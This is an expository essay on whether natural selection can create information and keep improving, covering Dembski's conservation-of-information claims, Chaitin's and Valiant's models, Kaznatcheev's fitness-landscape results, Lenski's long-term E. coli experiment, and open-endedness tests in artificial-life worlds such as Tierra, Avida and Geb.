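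The "search for a search" argument uses a uniform baseline over possible searches. Felsenstein and English object in *Fitness surfaces and searches* that nearly all of these searches have nothing to do with evolution. Dembski, Ewert and Marks describe a search only by where it ends up, so their collection includes searches that ignore fitness and searches that move toward lower fitness. A population in which fitter variants leave more copies already belongs to a tiny and unusually successful minority of these searches, though no one chose it from the collection.

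To show how successful such a search can be, they imagine a creature whose genome is a stretch of 1,000 DNA bases. Each base can change into three others, so a genome has 3,000 neighbours that differ from it by one base. In each generation the creature moves to the fittest neighbour if that one is fitter than itself. The target is the fittest genome of all, and the creature finds it within one step if it starts there or at one of the target's 3,000 neighbours. Its chance is therefore about 3,001 times that of a single blind guess. This holds even on a "white-noise" landscape, where each genome's fitness is random and unrelated to its neighbours' fitness. English also ran simulations on such landscapes, and the creature typically got stuck on peaks higher than 99.98% of all points.

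Blind guessing would match both of these results. In one step the creature examines 3,001 genomes, and 3,001 blind guesses would have the same chance of finding the target. The best of several thousand blind guesses would also typically beat 99.98% of all points. On white noise, selection does no better than the same number of guesses, as the no free lunch theorems require. Felsenstein and English have shown that a search can have active information (11.6 bits after one step) without anyone having put knowledge into it.

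Their argument about smooth landscapes is much stronger. In the most favourable case, there are no local peaks and every step brings the creature closer to the target, so it can reach the target within 49 steps from about 1.2 × 10¹⁰⁷ different starting points. This is about 356 bits of active information, out of the 2,000 bits needed to be certain of success. Blind guessing with the same number of trials, about 147,000, would gain 17 bits, so nearly all of the advantage comes from the shape of the landscape.

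Real landscapes are rougher than that, but they are nothing like white noise. Felsenstein and English think ordinary physics explains why. Forces weaken with distance, so most parts of a body affect one another only slightly, and the effects of two mutations can often be predicted from the effects of each. Wein had similarly argued that physical laws are mostly continuous functions, in which a small change in input produces a small change in output, so a small change to an organism usually has a fairly small effect on its fitness. He adds that there will be exceptions and that many mutations are catastrophic.

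Wein also argues that the no free lunch theorems cannot apply to biology, because an organism's fitness depends on the rest of the population. Wolpert and Macready's later conclusions about coevolution weaken this objection, but the case against Dembski doesn't depend on it.

### Dembski's replies

Dembski (2022), replying to a book by the mathematician Jason Rosenhouse, still maintains that the theorems cover every kind of search and that natural selection "merely siphons from existing sources of information". In two posts from January 2025, he discusses Dawkins's image of Mount Improbable, which has a sheer cliff on one side and, on the other, a gentle slope that evolution climbs in small steps. Dembski writes that the mountain might have been sheer on all sides, and that a mountain with gradual paths to the top may itself be improbable. In his view, biologists who appeal to smooth landscapes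 still have to explain why the landscapes are smooth.

*Conservation of arguments*, a post on The Panda's Thumb, replied a month later that smooth landscapes are improbable only if every possible landscape is equally likely. If that were so, then on a typical landscape, changing one base of a human genome would do as much damage as changing 2.25 billion of them at once. A mutation that affects earwax would interact strongly and unpredictably with one that affects the kidneys. No known organism works like this. The post also lists people who had refuted Dembski's use of the no free lunch theorems years before, including Wein, Tellgren and the mathematician Ole Häggström.

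Dembski can still ask why physics has regular laws. The question is fair but old, and active information does not help answer it, because nobody knows what range of possible laws to compare ours with or how likely each of them was. Biologists want to know what evolution can do in the universe we have, and Felsenstein and English suggest that Dembski raise his question with cosmologists.

Later in 2025, Dembski published *Nature's Missing Law of Information*, a monograph that presents conservation of information as a law of nature. He compares it to the second law of thermodynamics because both state what cannot happen. He had made a similar claim long before, and Devine (2014) describes an earlier version as a proposed fourth law of thermodynamics. The comparison makes the new law seem better supported than it is. Engineers have tested the second law against every machine they have built,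 whereas conservation of information depends on treating all searches as equally likely, an assumption that no experiment has supported.

The monograph opens with the claim that evolutionary algorithms put out only information that someone first programmed into them. In the Peaceful Science forum thread *Biocomplexity article by William Dembski scores 2*, a participant answers with an anecdote about a supporter of intelligent design who insisted that a certain genetic algorithm was merely returning what its programmer had put in, but then failed to find the solution that the algorithm found. This is only one story from a forum, but it illustrates the ambiguity in saying that an answer was built in. The program's test determined which solutions were good, so in one sense the answer was already there, but no one could use it until a search found it.

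Dembski has also applied his principle to AI. In *Information, Evolution & AI* (Mind Matters News, 2025), he introduces it with a hunt for a hidden Easter egg and argues that AI is a tool, not a mind. The principle cannot establish that either, because it applies to any searcher, including a human.

Much of Dembski and Marks's accounting is sound. Active information is a legitimate measure of how far a search outperforms a stated baseline. The search-for-a-search theorem correctly implies that choosing a method blindly, from a range in which helpful and harmful methods balance, gains nothing on average. Dembski and Marks also ask researchers who simulate evolution to report how hard their problem is for a blind search and how much help the program had. This is good practice, and it would be useful for self-improving AI systems too, provided researchers also report what kind of help it was.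 But none of this shows that the help must have come from a mind.

### Information that is there but out of reach

Information theory has a conservation result that does not depend on any assumption about which searches are likely. The *mutual information* between two quantities X and Y, written I(X; Y), is the number of bits by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other, on average. Suppose that Z depends on X only through Y. The *data-processing inequality* then states that

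I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y).

Let X be the lock's combination, Y a note listing whether each dial's digit is even or odd, and Z whatever the thief works out from the note. The note contains 5 bits of information about the combination, so the thief's conclusions can't contain more than 5 bits about it, however long the thief thinks.

The inequality applies only while the thief stays away from the lock. Each combination the thief tries provides a new observation, and even a failed attempt rules out that combination. Any search with an outside evaluator can gain information in the same way. In natural selection, the environment tests every organism, and the results affect which genes the next generation inherits. The genome can therefore accumulate information about the environment that wasn't in the starting genomes, without violating the inequality.

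Even without new observations, the inequality limits a search less than it seems to. Hector Zenil and colleagues explain why in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, a paper otherwise sceptical of AI systems that train on their own output. They distinguish the total information in data from the part that a learner with limited time and computing power can extract.

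Their example is a row of *n* positions, one of which holds a 1 while all the others hold a 0. The 1 is equally likely to be anywhere. The row as a whole fixes its position completely, so it contains log₂ *n* bits about it. A learner who has time to inspect only *b* positions obtains, on average,

log₂ *n* − ((*n* − *b*)/*n*) log₂(*n* − *b*) bits.

With 1,024 positions, the row contains 10 bits. If the learner inspects 512 positions, it has a 50% chance of finding the 1 and gaining all 10 bits. Otherwise, 512 positions remain and it has gained 1 bit. On average, it gains 5.5 bits from the first half and the other 4.5 from inspecting the rest. The learner knows more after the extra work, even though the row never changed and the work created no information about where the 1 was.

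A problem can determine its answer long before anyone finds it. A large number determines its prime factors, yet finding them may take years. The rules of Go determine what perfect play is, and nobody has worked it out. In this sense a search only gives back what was already there, but that can include a great deal that no person has ever known.

Zenil and colleagues conclude that a limit on total information cannot show which of two methods will discover more, because it applies to both. They add that a system can keep learning by computing more from the evidence it has or by gathering new evidence through measurement and experiment. Only new evidence increases the total information. The sceptical argument assumes that what people built into an AI system can take it only so far. The data-processing inequality supports this for facts about the world that the system cannot observe. It sets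 no such limit in mathematics, where the axioms already determine which statements have proofs and the whole difficulty is finding those proofs.

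## How far and how fast can natural selection go without foresight?

Natural selection can keep gaining information from new tests, but tests take time. A search that would eventually succeed is useless if it needs more tests than the Earth's history allows, so theorists have tried to work out how many tests selection needs.

### Blind search, selection and a designer

In *To a mathematical theory of evolution and biological creativity* (2010), the mathematician Gregory Chaitin models organisms as computer programs. Each program prints a whole number, and a larger number means a fitter program. BB(*N*), the Busy Beaver function, is the largest number that a program of at most *N* bits can print. It grows faster than any function a computer can calculate, so a fitter program is always possible.

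The model contains one organism at a time. A mutation is itself a program, which takes the organism as input and returns an altered one, and a mutation *n* bits long occurs with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The new organism replaces the old one only if it prints a larger number. Chaitin compares three ways of reaching a fitness of about BB(*N*). Leaving out constant and logarithmic factors, they take this many tries:

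| Method | Tries | If *N* = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Blind search, which starts afresh each time | 2ᴺ | about 10¹⁵ |
| Random mutations that build on earlier successes | *N*² | 2,500 |
| A designer who applies the best mutations in order | *N* | 50 |

Random mutation does so well because of one family of mutations. Let Ω be the probability that a program made of random bits eventually stops. An organism can store a number ρ, run all possible programs side by side until those that have stopped account for a probability of ρ, and print how many have stopped. The closer ρ is to Ω from below, the longer this takes and the larger the printed number. If ρ is greater than Ω, the organism runs forever and prints nothing.

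The mutation M*ₖ* raises ρ by 1/2*ᵏ*. Finding Ω is then like weighing an object with weights of a half, a quarter and an eighth of a kilogram, and so on, removing any weight that makes the total too heavy. A designer applies M₁, M₂ and M₃ in order and gets one more binary digit of Ω right each time. With random mutation, M*ₖ* takes about *k* tries to turn up, so getting *N* digits right takes about 1 + 2 + … + *N* tries, or roughly *N*²/2. Mutations that arrive in the wrong order do no harm. Chaitin proved only that random mutation is at least this fast, and he leaves open whether it could be as fast as the designer.

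Chaitin's model depends on an *oracle*, an idealised source of answers that no program can compute. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. The model needs the oracle to determine this so that it can reject mutants that run forever. It also needs an oracle to skip mutations that never finish producing a mutant, a use Chaitin himself calls questionable. Each answer about a mutant supplies one bit of Ω, so the information that builds up in the organism comes from the evaluator, which is perfect in this model.

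Natural selection needs no oracle to eliminate a bacterium, but Chaitin's mutations are also far more powerful than copying errors in DNA, since a single one can analyse an organism and rewrite it completely. When he allowed only small random changes to a program's bits, he could not prove that evolution would accumulate anything. The model therefore shows that selection can vastly outperform blind search when the mutations suit the problem, but it does not show that biological mutations meet that condition.

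The impossible oracle may matter less because, according to *Emergence and algorithmic information dynamics of systems and observers* (2021), Felipe Abrahão proved a similar result for programs with a time limit, which need about *n*²(log *n*)² mutations to reach *n* bits of complexity. A computer can check whether such a program stops by running it until time is up. However, *Algorithmically probable mutations reproduce aspects of evolution* (2017) describes a formal definition of open-ended evolution that Chaitin's original model meets but no system with computable dynamics can. That definition would rule out every computer program, however inventive its output, so it seems too strict to be very useful.

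### What an overall score can teach

Chaitin's organisms only have to print large numbers. In 2009 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant asked which useful behaviours selection can produce in a feasible time. Computer scientists usually call a task feasible if the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of its size *n*, such as *n*². For *n* = 100, a task that takes *n*² steps needs 10,000, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰.

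Bhattacharya (2013) describes Valiant's model of evolution in *Evolution and Computational Learning Theory*. An organism meets combinations of *n* conditions, each present or absent, and responds to each combination with yes (+1) or no (−1). An ideal function *f* gives the best response to every combination *x*, and the organism's function *r* gives its actual response. Its performance is the average of *f*(*x*)*r*(*x*), weighted by how often each combination occurs. An organism that is always right scores 1, and one that is right half the time scores 0.

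In each generation the organism produces a feasible number of variants, and each variant goes through a feasible number of experiences. If any variants do better than the current organism by at least a set margin, one of them takes over. Otherwise, a variant that does about as well as the current organism takes over. Valiant calls a class of functions *evolvable* if this process can get as close as one likes to a score of 1 in a feasible number of generations, for every ideal function in the class and from any starting point.

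Rules of the form "respond only if all of these conditions are present" are evolvable when every combination of conditions is equally common. Suppose the best rule is to respond only if A and B are both present. An organism that responds to an irrelevant condition C scores 0, one that responds to A scores 1/2, and one that requires both A and B scores 1. Selection can reach the best rule because a partly correct rule already scores higher than an irrelevant one.

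Parity rules, under which an organism responds if an odd number of conditions in a particular set are present, are not evolvable. If the correct set is A and B, an organism that checks only A is right exactly half the time, and so is one that checks A, B and C. With 20 possible conditions there are 1,048,576 parity rules, and all but the correct one are right half the time, so selection cannot favor one wrong parity rule over another. Valiant proved that other kinds of rules cannot serve as intermediate steps either.

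A student who saw individual cases with the correct answers could find the parity rule by solving a set of equations. Selection can't do this because it acts only on the overall score, which doesn't show which responses were right. Vitaly Feldman made this precise by proving that evolvability is equivalent, within feasible limits, to learning from the correlation between guesses and correct answers. *Distribution-Independent Evolvability of Linear Threshold Functions* (2011) describes this result and shows that selection can do more with a finer score. If organisms can give intermediate responses and are penalized by the square of their error, selection can reach every class of rules that a learner could master from statistical summaries of the data, as long as the mix of conditions stays fixed, but this still excludes parity.

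### Peaks that selection never reaches

Sewall Wright, who introduced the fitness landscape, thought selection would easily carry a species to the nearest peak and that the hard part was reaching a higher one. Kaznatcheev (2013), in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, questions whether even the nearest peak is easy to reach. He uses the standard NK model, in which a genome has *n* genes, each in one of two forms, and each gene's contribution to fitness depends on its own form and those of *K* other genes. If *K* is 0, every uphill path reaches the peak within *n* steps. If *K* is 2 or more, there are landscapes and starting points from which every uphill path to a peak takes at least 2ᶜⁿ steps, where *c* is a positive constant.

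Kaznatcheev proved this without further assumptions. He also makes the broader claim that if the hardest problems of finding local peaks have no fast algorithm, as most computer scientists assume, then no evolutionary mechanism, whether sex, large mutations or random drift, can reach a local peak on all such landscapes in a feasible time.

Even a landscape with one peak and a short path to it can take a very long time to climb. *Simulating Evolution on Fitness Landscapes represented by Valued Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2019) describes Kaznatcheev's construction of such a landscape for populations that always move to the fittest neighbour. The construction adds two genes to a landscape that takes *k* steps to climb. The population climbs the old landscape, changes the two new genes, and then has to undo its earlier climb, for a total of 2(*k* + 1) steps. Repeating this up to 120 genes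 gives 2⁶¹ − 2 steps, about five times the number of seconds since the Big Bang. Yet the peak differs from the starting genome in only two genes, and Kaznatcheev proved that a two-step uphill path leads to it. The population misses this path because a steeper step is always available.

A landscape can be hard to climb even when the interactions between genes are sparse. In *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three*, Kaznatcheev and Volgering (2026) built such a landscape from groups of eight genes linked in a chain. Every uphill path from a particular starting point is exponentially long. But if the links between genes form a tree, with no loops, any climb takes at most *n*(*n* + 1)/2 steps, where *n* is the number of genes. For 120 genes, that is 7,260 steps.

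On a hard landscape, fitness can keep rising for longer than the Earth will exist, even though the landscape is finite and has a highest point. Kaznatcheev therefore suggests that biologists stop assuming organisms sit at peaks. But his theorems concern the worst cases, and nobody knows how common such landscapes are in nature. When he wrote, the largest landscape that biologists had measured completely involved six genes. Srivastava, Bank and colleagues report in *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (2026) that much larger datasets have since appeared. They also argue that common measures of a landscape's shape, such as its number of peaks, poorly predict whether a population will reach a high peak.

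A lineage may keep improving for billions of years and still never reach a particular distant design. *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues, 2014) calculates how long a population needs to find a sequence with a particular new function. On many fitness landscapes, that time grows exponentially with the sequence's length, even when selection favours movement towards the target over a wide area. The search becomes feasible if a process such as gene duplication keeps producing fresh copies of a starting sequence not far from the target.

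### 75,000 generations of bacteria

The longest-running test of whether fitness levels off began on 24 February 1988, when the biologist Richard Lenski started 12 populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from the same ancestral strain. Every day, researchers transfer 1% of each population to a fresh flask, where it grows a hundredfold over about 6.6 generations. *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* describes how they freeze samples every 500 generations. The bacteria revive when thawed, so researchers can test how evolved bacteria compete with their ancestors.

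Fitness here means how fast the evolved bacteria multiply in such a contest, compared with the ancestor. They do not do better in every way, because when grown alone they produce fewer but larger cells than the ancestor, according to *The stagnation paradox*.

Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski reported the results up to 50,000 generations in 2013. By then, relative fitness had risen from 1 to about 1.7, and the gains were getting smaller. They compared two curves for fitness *w* after *t* generations, each with two adjustable constants, *a* and *b*:

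- Hyperbola: *w* = 1 + *at*/(*t* + *b*), which levels off at 1 + *a*.
- Power law: *w* = (1 + *bt*)*ᵃ*, which slows down but has no upper limit.

*Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* reports that a hyperbola and a power law both fitted the fitness data well, but the power law fitted much better. The stronger evidence for the power law is that, when fitted to only the first 20,000 generations, it accurately predicted later fitness, while the hyperbola underestimated it.

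The curve can't hold forever, because a bacterium can't divide instantly, so "no upper limit" should not be taken too literally. When Wiser and colleagues extrapolated the curve to 2.5 billion generations, they got a relative fitness of only about 4.7. Still, 50,000 generations in an unchanging flask were not enough to exhaust the possible improvements.

Kaznatcheev's later work is consistent with this power law, as a University of Oxford notice, *New research using theoretical computer science to understand evolution*, says, but the bacteria could produce one without a hard landscape. In *What is adaptation by natural selection?*, Lenski explains that a simple model gives the same curve from two ordinary effects. Lineages with different beneficial mutations compete, so some good mutations are lost, and a given mutation helps less in a genome that is already fit. Kaznatcheev also concedes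 that the bacteria might be moving between peaks that are easy to reach.

Benjamin Good and colleagues (2017) sequenced DNA from all 12 populations at 500-generation intervals up to generation 60,000. The genomes kept changing at an almost steady rate even as fitness gains slowed, as *Dynamics of genetic variation in transcription factors* also describes. Although the experimenters kept the flask the same, Good and colleagues found lineages in most of the populations that had coexisted for thousands of generations, probably because each depended partly on conditions the others had created.

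The most famous change was the ability to feed on citrate, a chemical in the growth medium from the start. *E. coli* normally cannot do this when oxygen is present, but one population began to after about 31,500 generations. Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski (2008) revived earlier samples of this population and let them evolve again. Only bacteria from after generation 20,000 gave rise to the ability again, which suggests that earlier mutations had made it more likely. Later work traced the ability to a duplication that placed an existing transporter gene beside a DNA switch that is active in oxygen.

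Dustin Van Hofwegen, Carolyn Hovde and Scott Minnich (2016) obtained bacteria that could use citrate in as few as 12 generations by selecting for them directly. They argued that the long wait in Lenski's experiment reflected its conditions rather than the difficulty of the change. This is a fair objection to calling citrate use a rare leap, but the ability still appeared in Lenski's experiment without anyone selecting for it, and it gave the bacteria a new food. Many other beneficial mutations in the experiment disabled genes that the bacteria did not need there, so fitness can rise without the bacteria becoming more sophisticated.

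The populations had reached 73,500 generations when the COVID-19 pandemic forced researchers to freeze them. The experiment has since resumed, and *Bacterial evolution during human infection* puts the total at more than 75,000. In 2022 Lenski handed the experiment to Jeffrey Barrick at the University of Texas at Austin.

### When genomes decay

Genomes can accumulate harmful mutations over generations, and population geneticists know a good deal about when this happens. Some critics of evolution argue that it is inevitable. Most mutations that affect fitness are harmful. In a population without sex, offspring inherit all of their parent's mutations, so if the individuals with the fewest harmful mutations happen to leave no offspring, that class is lost unless a new mutation reverses an old one. The next-best class can then disappear in the same way. This process is called Muller's ratchet,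 after the geneticist Hermann Muller, who described it in 1964.

In 1978 John Haigh gave a formula for the number of individuals without harmful mutations, whose loss drives Muller's ratchet, the build-up of such mutations in an asexual population. If there are *N* individuals, each newborn has on average *U* new harmful mutations, and each mutation lowers fitness by a fraction *s*, then about *N*e^(−*U*/*s*) individuals have none. With *U* = 1 and *s* = 0.1, a population of 10,000 has on average fewer than one such individual, and the ratchet turns quickly. A population of ten million has about 450 and is much safer. If *U* is only 0.01 and *s* is unchanged, even the population of 10,000 has about 9,000. Sex also helps, because it can combine the undamaged parts of two genomes.

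When harmful mutations lower the fitness of a small population, it can shrink further. Chance then plays a larger part in which genes survive, so harmful mutations spread more easily and fitness falls again. Michael Lynch and Wilfried Gabriel analysed this cycle in 1990 and called it *mutational meltdown*. It can end in extinction, but not every small population goes through it. The last woolly mammoths lived on Wrangel Island, off Siberia, in a population of a few hundred. Marianne Dehasque and colleagues (2024) found that the mammoths accumulated mildly harmful mutations while selection removed the worst ones, and that their numbers stayed stable for about 6,000 years.

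John Sanford, a plant geneticist and creationist, argues in his 2005 book *Genetic Entropy* that every genome must deteriorate, because most mutations are harmful but too slightly for selection to remove. His argument has some basis in population genetics. Selection has almost no effect on a mutation that changes fitness by less than about 1/(2*N*), where *N* is the effective population size, and each child is born with around 70 new mutations. Alexey Kondrashov, a geneticist who is not a creationist, asked in 1995 why we had not died a hundred times over.

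Most of those 70 mutations probably do nothing, since only about a tenth of the human genome shows signs that selection preserves it. Sanford also assumes that beneficial mutations stay negligibly rare however far a genome has decayed, but they become more common as damage accumulates, because each slightly harmful change is one that a later mutation could reverse or compensate for. The decline can therefore level off before the population dies out.

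The fitness of Lenski's bacteria rose for tens of thousands of generations, which is direct evidence against a law that every genome must decline in fitness. Fitness rose even in the six of the 12 populations that evolved much higher mutation rates. This does not prove that small populations with high mutation rates are safe from decline, because the researchers transfer several million cells from each flask every day.

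Sanford's main example from nature is a strain of human H1N1 influenza. He and Robert Carter reported in 2012 that it had accumulated mutations since 1918, and they attributed its disappearance in 2009 to the resulting genetic decay. But it disappeared when a new H1N1 strain spread around the world and displaced it. Influenza viruses in wild birds also mutate rapidly, and they have not died out.

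### Progress, or only spread?

Selection may be able to continue for billions of years without running down, but Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Full House* (1996) that the history of life is mostly not a story of progress. Life began near the lowest complexity a living thing can have, so it could hardly become simpler. Even if lineages were equally likely to gain or lose complexity, the complexity of the most complex organism alive would tend to rise over time.

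Gould compared this to a drunkard staggering along a pavement with a wall on one side. If his steps are of equal length and each is equally likely to be towards the wall or away from it, after 10,000 steps he will be about 80 steps from the wall on average, but he is more likely to be right beside it than at any other particular distance. Bacteria have stayed near the wall for over three billion years and remain extremely successful. Gould saw humans as part of a thin tail far from the wall, not the outcome of a general trend.

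The palaeontologist Daniel McShea proposed ways to distinguish driven from passive trends in complexity. In a *driven* trend, most lineages become more complex, so descendants should usually be more complex than their ancestors and the minimum complexity should rise. In a *passive* trend, lineages merely spread away from a lower limit. When McShea compared the backbones of fossil mammals with those of their descendants, he found no general tendency towards greater complexity. Kaznatcheev suggests that endless climbing explains a steady increase in complexity, and cites a 1991 article by McShea as evidence of that increase. But McShea wrote the article to point out how little evidence there was for it.

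Selection can still raise the minimum complexity when a task requires it. Joshi, Tononi and Koch (2013), in *The Minimal Complexity of Adapting Agents Increases with Fitness*, evolved the brains of simulated creatures that had to get through a maze quickly. The lowest complexity found among their brains rose with the creatures' fitness. A lower limit like Gould's wall can therefore rise as a task becomes more demanding, but bacteria have never faced a task like this one. The fossil record gives good reason to expect some lineages to become more complex, but much less reason to expect that all of them will.

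### What a changing environment adds

Under a fixed test, as in Lenski's flasks, selection can keep producing improvements for a very long time, but the gains become tiny. Outside the laboratory, the test itself changes. Valiant noted that a series of different ideal functions could lead selection to more complex structures than it could reach in a single stage, because each stage builds on the last. A change in the environment can also make previously unhelpful mutations beneficial, so a population that had stopped improving can improve again.

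Other organisms are a constant source of such changes. In 2012 Justin Meyer and colleagues grew *E. coli* with a virus that normally enters it through one surface protein. The bacteria evolved to make much less of this protein. In about a quarter of the 96 flasks, the virus then acquired several mutations and began to enter through a different protein.

Evolutionary change does not necessarily lead to progress by any lasting measure. The palaeontologist Leigh Van Valen observed in 1973 that long-established groups of species seemed to go extinct at the same rate as recent ones. He proposed that species must keep adapting just to maintain their chances of survival, because their competitors and parasites are adapting too. Each generation may outcompete its predecessors without the population growing.

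## Why do artificial worlds of evolving programs level off?

Rivals and parasites help keep natural selection going, so programmers have tried to get the same effect in software by building small worlds in which programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for space and computing time. As in nature, survival is the evaluator and there is no target. But most of these worlds produce a burst of new forms and then very few, which is not what happens in nature.

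### Tierra and Avida

In 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray wrote a self-copying program of 80 instructions and released it into Tierra, a simulated computer. Ray explains in *What Tierra Is* that he designed the computer so that its machine code could evolve when random errors flip bits. Each program occupies a block of memory and receives slices of processor time. When the memory fills up, a routine called the reaper deletes programs, mostly the oldest and those that make errors. Programs leave descendants only if they copy themselves before the reaper deletes them, and nobody scores them.

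Short programs take less time to copy, so the programs in Tierra shrank. According to the University of Delaware magazine Messenger, the smallest had only 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times faster than the ancestor. A program in Tierra can also run instructions that belong to another program, so a parasite of 45 instructions could lack copying code and use its host's. Some hosts became immune. Hyper-parasites then evolved that captured the processor time of parasites that tried to use them. Later, there were groups of hyper-parasites that could reproduce only together, and cheats that exploited the groups. Ray (1995) stresses that all this emerged from one ancestor that contained only the code for copying itself.

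Standish, in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, reports that Tierra and its successor Avida both produced a rich variety of programs at first and then petered out. Ray had reasoned in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* that evolving machine code should be able to reach any level of complexity, because instruction sets like Tierra's can express any computation. But a language can express programs that selection would never find.

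In Avida, researchers can reward programs with extra processor time for performing tasks, usually logical operations on numbers. In 2003 Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria and colleagues rewarded nine logic functions, with larger rewards for the harder ones. The hardest function compares two numbers bit by bit and reports where they agree. It evolved in 23 of 50 populations. When the researchers rewarded only this function, it evolved in none of 50. The simpler functions had supplied parts that evolution could reuse, and the rewards had kept those parts in the population. Avida guides evolution more than Tierra does, because people wrote the list of tasks. Once a population performs every task on the list, it can improve only by performing them more efficiently.

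### Longer programs, but not more complex ones

Tierra's preference for short programs may only partly explain why complexity did not grow. When Standish removed this preference by giving each program processor time in proportion to its length, programs grew from 80 instructions to as many as 526 within 1.4 billion executed instructions.

A long program can consist mostly of instructions that do nothing, so Standish measured complexity by counting how many different programs behave in the same way. If ω programs of length *s* behave alike, and each position can hold any of 32 instructions, the complexity in instructions is roughly

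*s* − log₃₂ ω.

If 20 of a program's 80 instructions could be anything without affecting its behaviour, then ω is 32²⁰ and the complexity is 60. Standish pitted the programs against each other in pairs to find out which ones behave alike, and sorted them into 26 types.

The original ancestor was the most complex of the 26, at about 70 instructions. A program of 397 instructions that appeared much later had a complexity of only about 34. Standish saw no sign of rising complexity in a run of six billion instructions. He notes, however, that this is not especially long for Tierra and that useless code might become useful later. The result also depends on his definition of behaviour, which includes only what happens when two programs meet.

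In *Tierra: The Character of Adaptation*, Winston Ewert, Dembski and Marks point out that Tierra never achieved its stated goal of a digital "Cambrian explosion", a reference to the rapid appearance of most major animal groups over 500 million years ago. They found that most of Tierra's adaptations removed or rearranged existing code, and that very few added new information. Their finding fits Standish's measurements and fairly describes a parasite that survives by losing its copying code. But it isn't true of evolving programs in general, since Avida's populations acquired logic functions that their ancestor lacked, with the help of the researchers' rewards.

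### How to measure unending novelty

Mark Bedau and Norman Packard devised *evolutionary activity statistics* to compare artificial worlds with life on Earth. They assume that a component which persists under selection is probably useful. Channon, in *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents*, sets out the procedure:

1. Choose what to count as a component, such as a gene or a species, and record when each one exists.
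2. Give each component one point for every time step in which it exists. Its running total is its activity, which drops to zero if the component disappears.
3. Add up the activities of all the components present to get the total activity. Divide by the number of components, the diversity, to get the mean.
4. Run a "shadow" with the same number of births and deaths at the same times, but choose at random who reproduces and who dies. This shows how long components last by luck alone.
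5. Pick a band of activity that is too high to be luck but too low for long-established components. Add up the activities within the band and divide by the diversity to get the new activity.

Suppose three genes have existed for 1,000, 400 and 20 steps. The total activity is 1,420 and the mean is about 473. If the band runs from 300 to 500, only the second gene counts as new and significant, and the new activity is 400/3, or about 133.

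The long-term trends in these figures separate three classes of system:

| Class | New activity | Diversity | Mean activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no adaptive evolution | zero | bounded | zero |
| 2: bounded evolution | positive | bounded | bounded |
| 3: unbounded evolution | positive | at least one of diversity and mean activity grows without limit | (see diversity) |

A world fails the test for class 3 if old genes persist but nothing new succeeds, or if new genes constantly replace each other and none lasts.

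The first comparison, in 1997, was between the fossil record and two artificial worlds, Evita and Bugs. Diversity and total activity rose strongly in the fossil record but not in the two programs, as de Pinho and Sinapayen (2026) recount in *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests*. A year later, Bedau, Emile Snyder and Packard placed fossil families in class 3, but not Echo, a simulated ecosystem. They suspected that no existing artificial system belonged in that class. Researchers also tested several other systems, including worlds similar to Tierra. According to Channon, none passed before his own program, Geb.

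### The world that passed

Geb is a grid of 400 squares, each of which can hold one creature. A string of bits determines how a creature's neural network develops, and the network controls whether the creature turns, moves, mates with the creature in front or kills it. The networks take their inputs from the networks of nearby creatures. There is no fitness function and no food, so selection comes entirely from what the creatures do to each other.

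In every run, the first species to dominate turned in tight circles while trying to fight and mate at the same time. Its members used each other's signals to keep moving. Then "rebels" appeared that picked up the same signals and turned to face the circling creatures before attacking. Channon saw that more species followed, but their networks were too complicated for him to work out what was new about them.

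He therefore applied the statistics, treating fragments of the creatures' developmental rules as components. In a typical run of six million time steps and more than 580 million births, total and mean activity kept rising, much faster than in the shadow, and new activity stayed positive. Diversity could not grow without limit because so few creatures fit on the grid. Geb belonged in class 3 because its mean activity seemed to have no limit. Seventeen of the 20 runs behaved this way. The other three failed when the population almost died out or stopped reproducing.

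Channon then found two faults in the test. The shadow starts out identical to the real world but drifts away, so after millions of steps it no longer shows what luck would do to the creatures that actually exist. The mean is also too easy to raise. If a world always holds ten genes and one of them never disappears, the mean rises forever even if the other nine keep coming and going. In his revised test, the shadow is reset to match the real world every 1,000 steps, and a component gains a point only if it survives in the real world and not in the shadow. The median has to rise as well as the mean. Geb passed again, except in three runs that came close to extinction and two that stagnated.

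Adam Stout and Lee Spector tried to build unlifelike programs that would pass the revised test. According to Channon, they failed, which gives the test some support. But the test measures whether new components keep spreading and lasting, which may not be what people want from open-ended evolution. Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, doubt that unbounded adaptation amounts to an explosion of complexity, and note that other researchers dispute whether a gene that persists must be useful. Nobody could say what Geb's later creatures had learned to do, so Geb's result is weak evidence of anything resembling the history of life.

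A March 2026 study by De Pinho and Sinapayen shows how much correcting for luck can matter. They tested ToLSim, a world in which agents move around a grid, eat one another and clone themselves. They counted genes, meaning particular values of inherited traits, such as a speed of 3. Judging the curves by eye, they found that total activity seemed to grow without limit in eight of 20 runs, levelled off in four and was unclear in the other eight. But none of the 20 runs passed Channon's revised test. New activity was almost always zero, and the corrected totals fell below zero, perhaps because random selection preserved more variety than real selection did. The researchers add that ToLSim might still pass if they counted individuals or species instead of genes, so whether a world passes may depend on what is counted.

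### Is the plateau real?

A world that seems to have levelled off might have changed if the experiment had run longer. Wiser, Dolson and colleagues tested this in *The Boundedness Illusion*, using Avida with rewards for 77 logic tasks. They let ten populations evolve for 200,000 generations and fitted two curves to each, one with a ceiling and one without, as Wiser had done for Lenski's bacteria. The curve with a ceiling fitted much better in all ten cases, whereas the curve without one had fitted the bacteria better.

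The researchers then took the most common program from each population, started ten new populations from it, and ran them for another 200,000 generations. Of the 100 new populations, 17 passed their predicted ceilings, which none would have done if the ceilings had been real. These 17 came from five of the ten original populations. In the most striking case, a population with a predicted ceiling of about 48 doublings of the original ancestor's fitness had barely improved for more than 100,000 generations. Six of its ten continuations passed the ceiling, and the best reached about 73 doublings.

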